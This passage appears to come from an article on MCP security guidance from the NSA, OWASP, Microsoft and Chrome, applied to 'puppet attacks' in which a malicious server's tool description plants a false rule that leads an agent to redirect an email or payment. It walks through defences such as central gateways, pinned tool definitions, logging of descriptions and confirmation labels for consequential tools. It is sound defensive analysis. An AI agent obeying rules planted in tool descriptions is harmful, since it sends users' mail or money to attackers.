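In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released guidance on MCP that aims to reduce risk without holding back useful systems (NSA press release, 2026). The guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), warns that agent systems bring "novel and systemic risks" that established defences don't handle adequately. The agency still considers authentication, authorisation and input validation necessary, although the redirected email would pass all three.

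TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists the weaknesses that the guidance covers, including poor access controls, badly designed approval steps, gaps in token management, and limited logging. Approval and logging matter most for puppet attacks, provided that logs record tool descriptions as well as calls.

OWASP, a non-profit focused on software security, publishes a list of the top ten MCP risks. According to Dhamsania, the list ranks poor token management and exposed secrets first. Dhamsania also cites a comparison with the NSA guidance in which two of the ten categories concern text that the agent reads and acts on. The other eight concern the surrounding infrastructure, such as credentials and permissions.

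A company that works through the list from the top would therefore start with problems that matter little for a puppet attack. That order may still be reasonable, since a leaked password can do more damage than a redirected email and an attacker may need less luck to use it. Eight of the ten categories also don't necessarily make up 80% of the risk. But a company that has dealt only with those eight could still have an agent that follows the adding tool's rule.

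Dhamsania reports that the NSA and Microsoft both favour a central gateway in front of all servers to manage identities, permissions and logs. Microsoft's guidance also recommends a registry that pins tool definitions. A central gateway could help with puppet attacks if it examined the tool descriptions from all of a user's servers together, as Invariant's scanner does.

Like a wallet, a gateway that handles only traffic between the host and its servers can't check the final call against the user's request unless the host sends it the expected recipient.

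For developers who offer tools on web pages through WebMCP, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends a label called `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return text from users or outside sources. The label could make an agent more careful with a malicious review on a shopping page. But it applies to a tool's results rather than its description, and the tool's own developer has to add it, which an attacker who has written a false rule into the description has no reason to do.

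A second label, `consequentialHint`, is more useful here. Developers should add it to tools that take significant or irreversible actions, such as transferring money, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user to confirm. In a puppet attack the payment tool is legitimate, so its developer has probably added the label, and the attacker's description can't remove it. It is safer for the browser to ask for confirmation, since a model misled by the false rule may not ask.

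This also suggests that a host should ignore an untrusted server's label when it marks a tool as harmless, because a false label could hide a dangerous action. The host can still accept labels that mark a tool as dangerous, since a false one only causes an unnecessary question.
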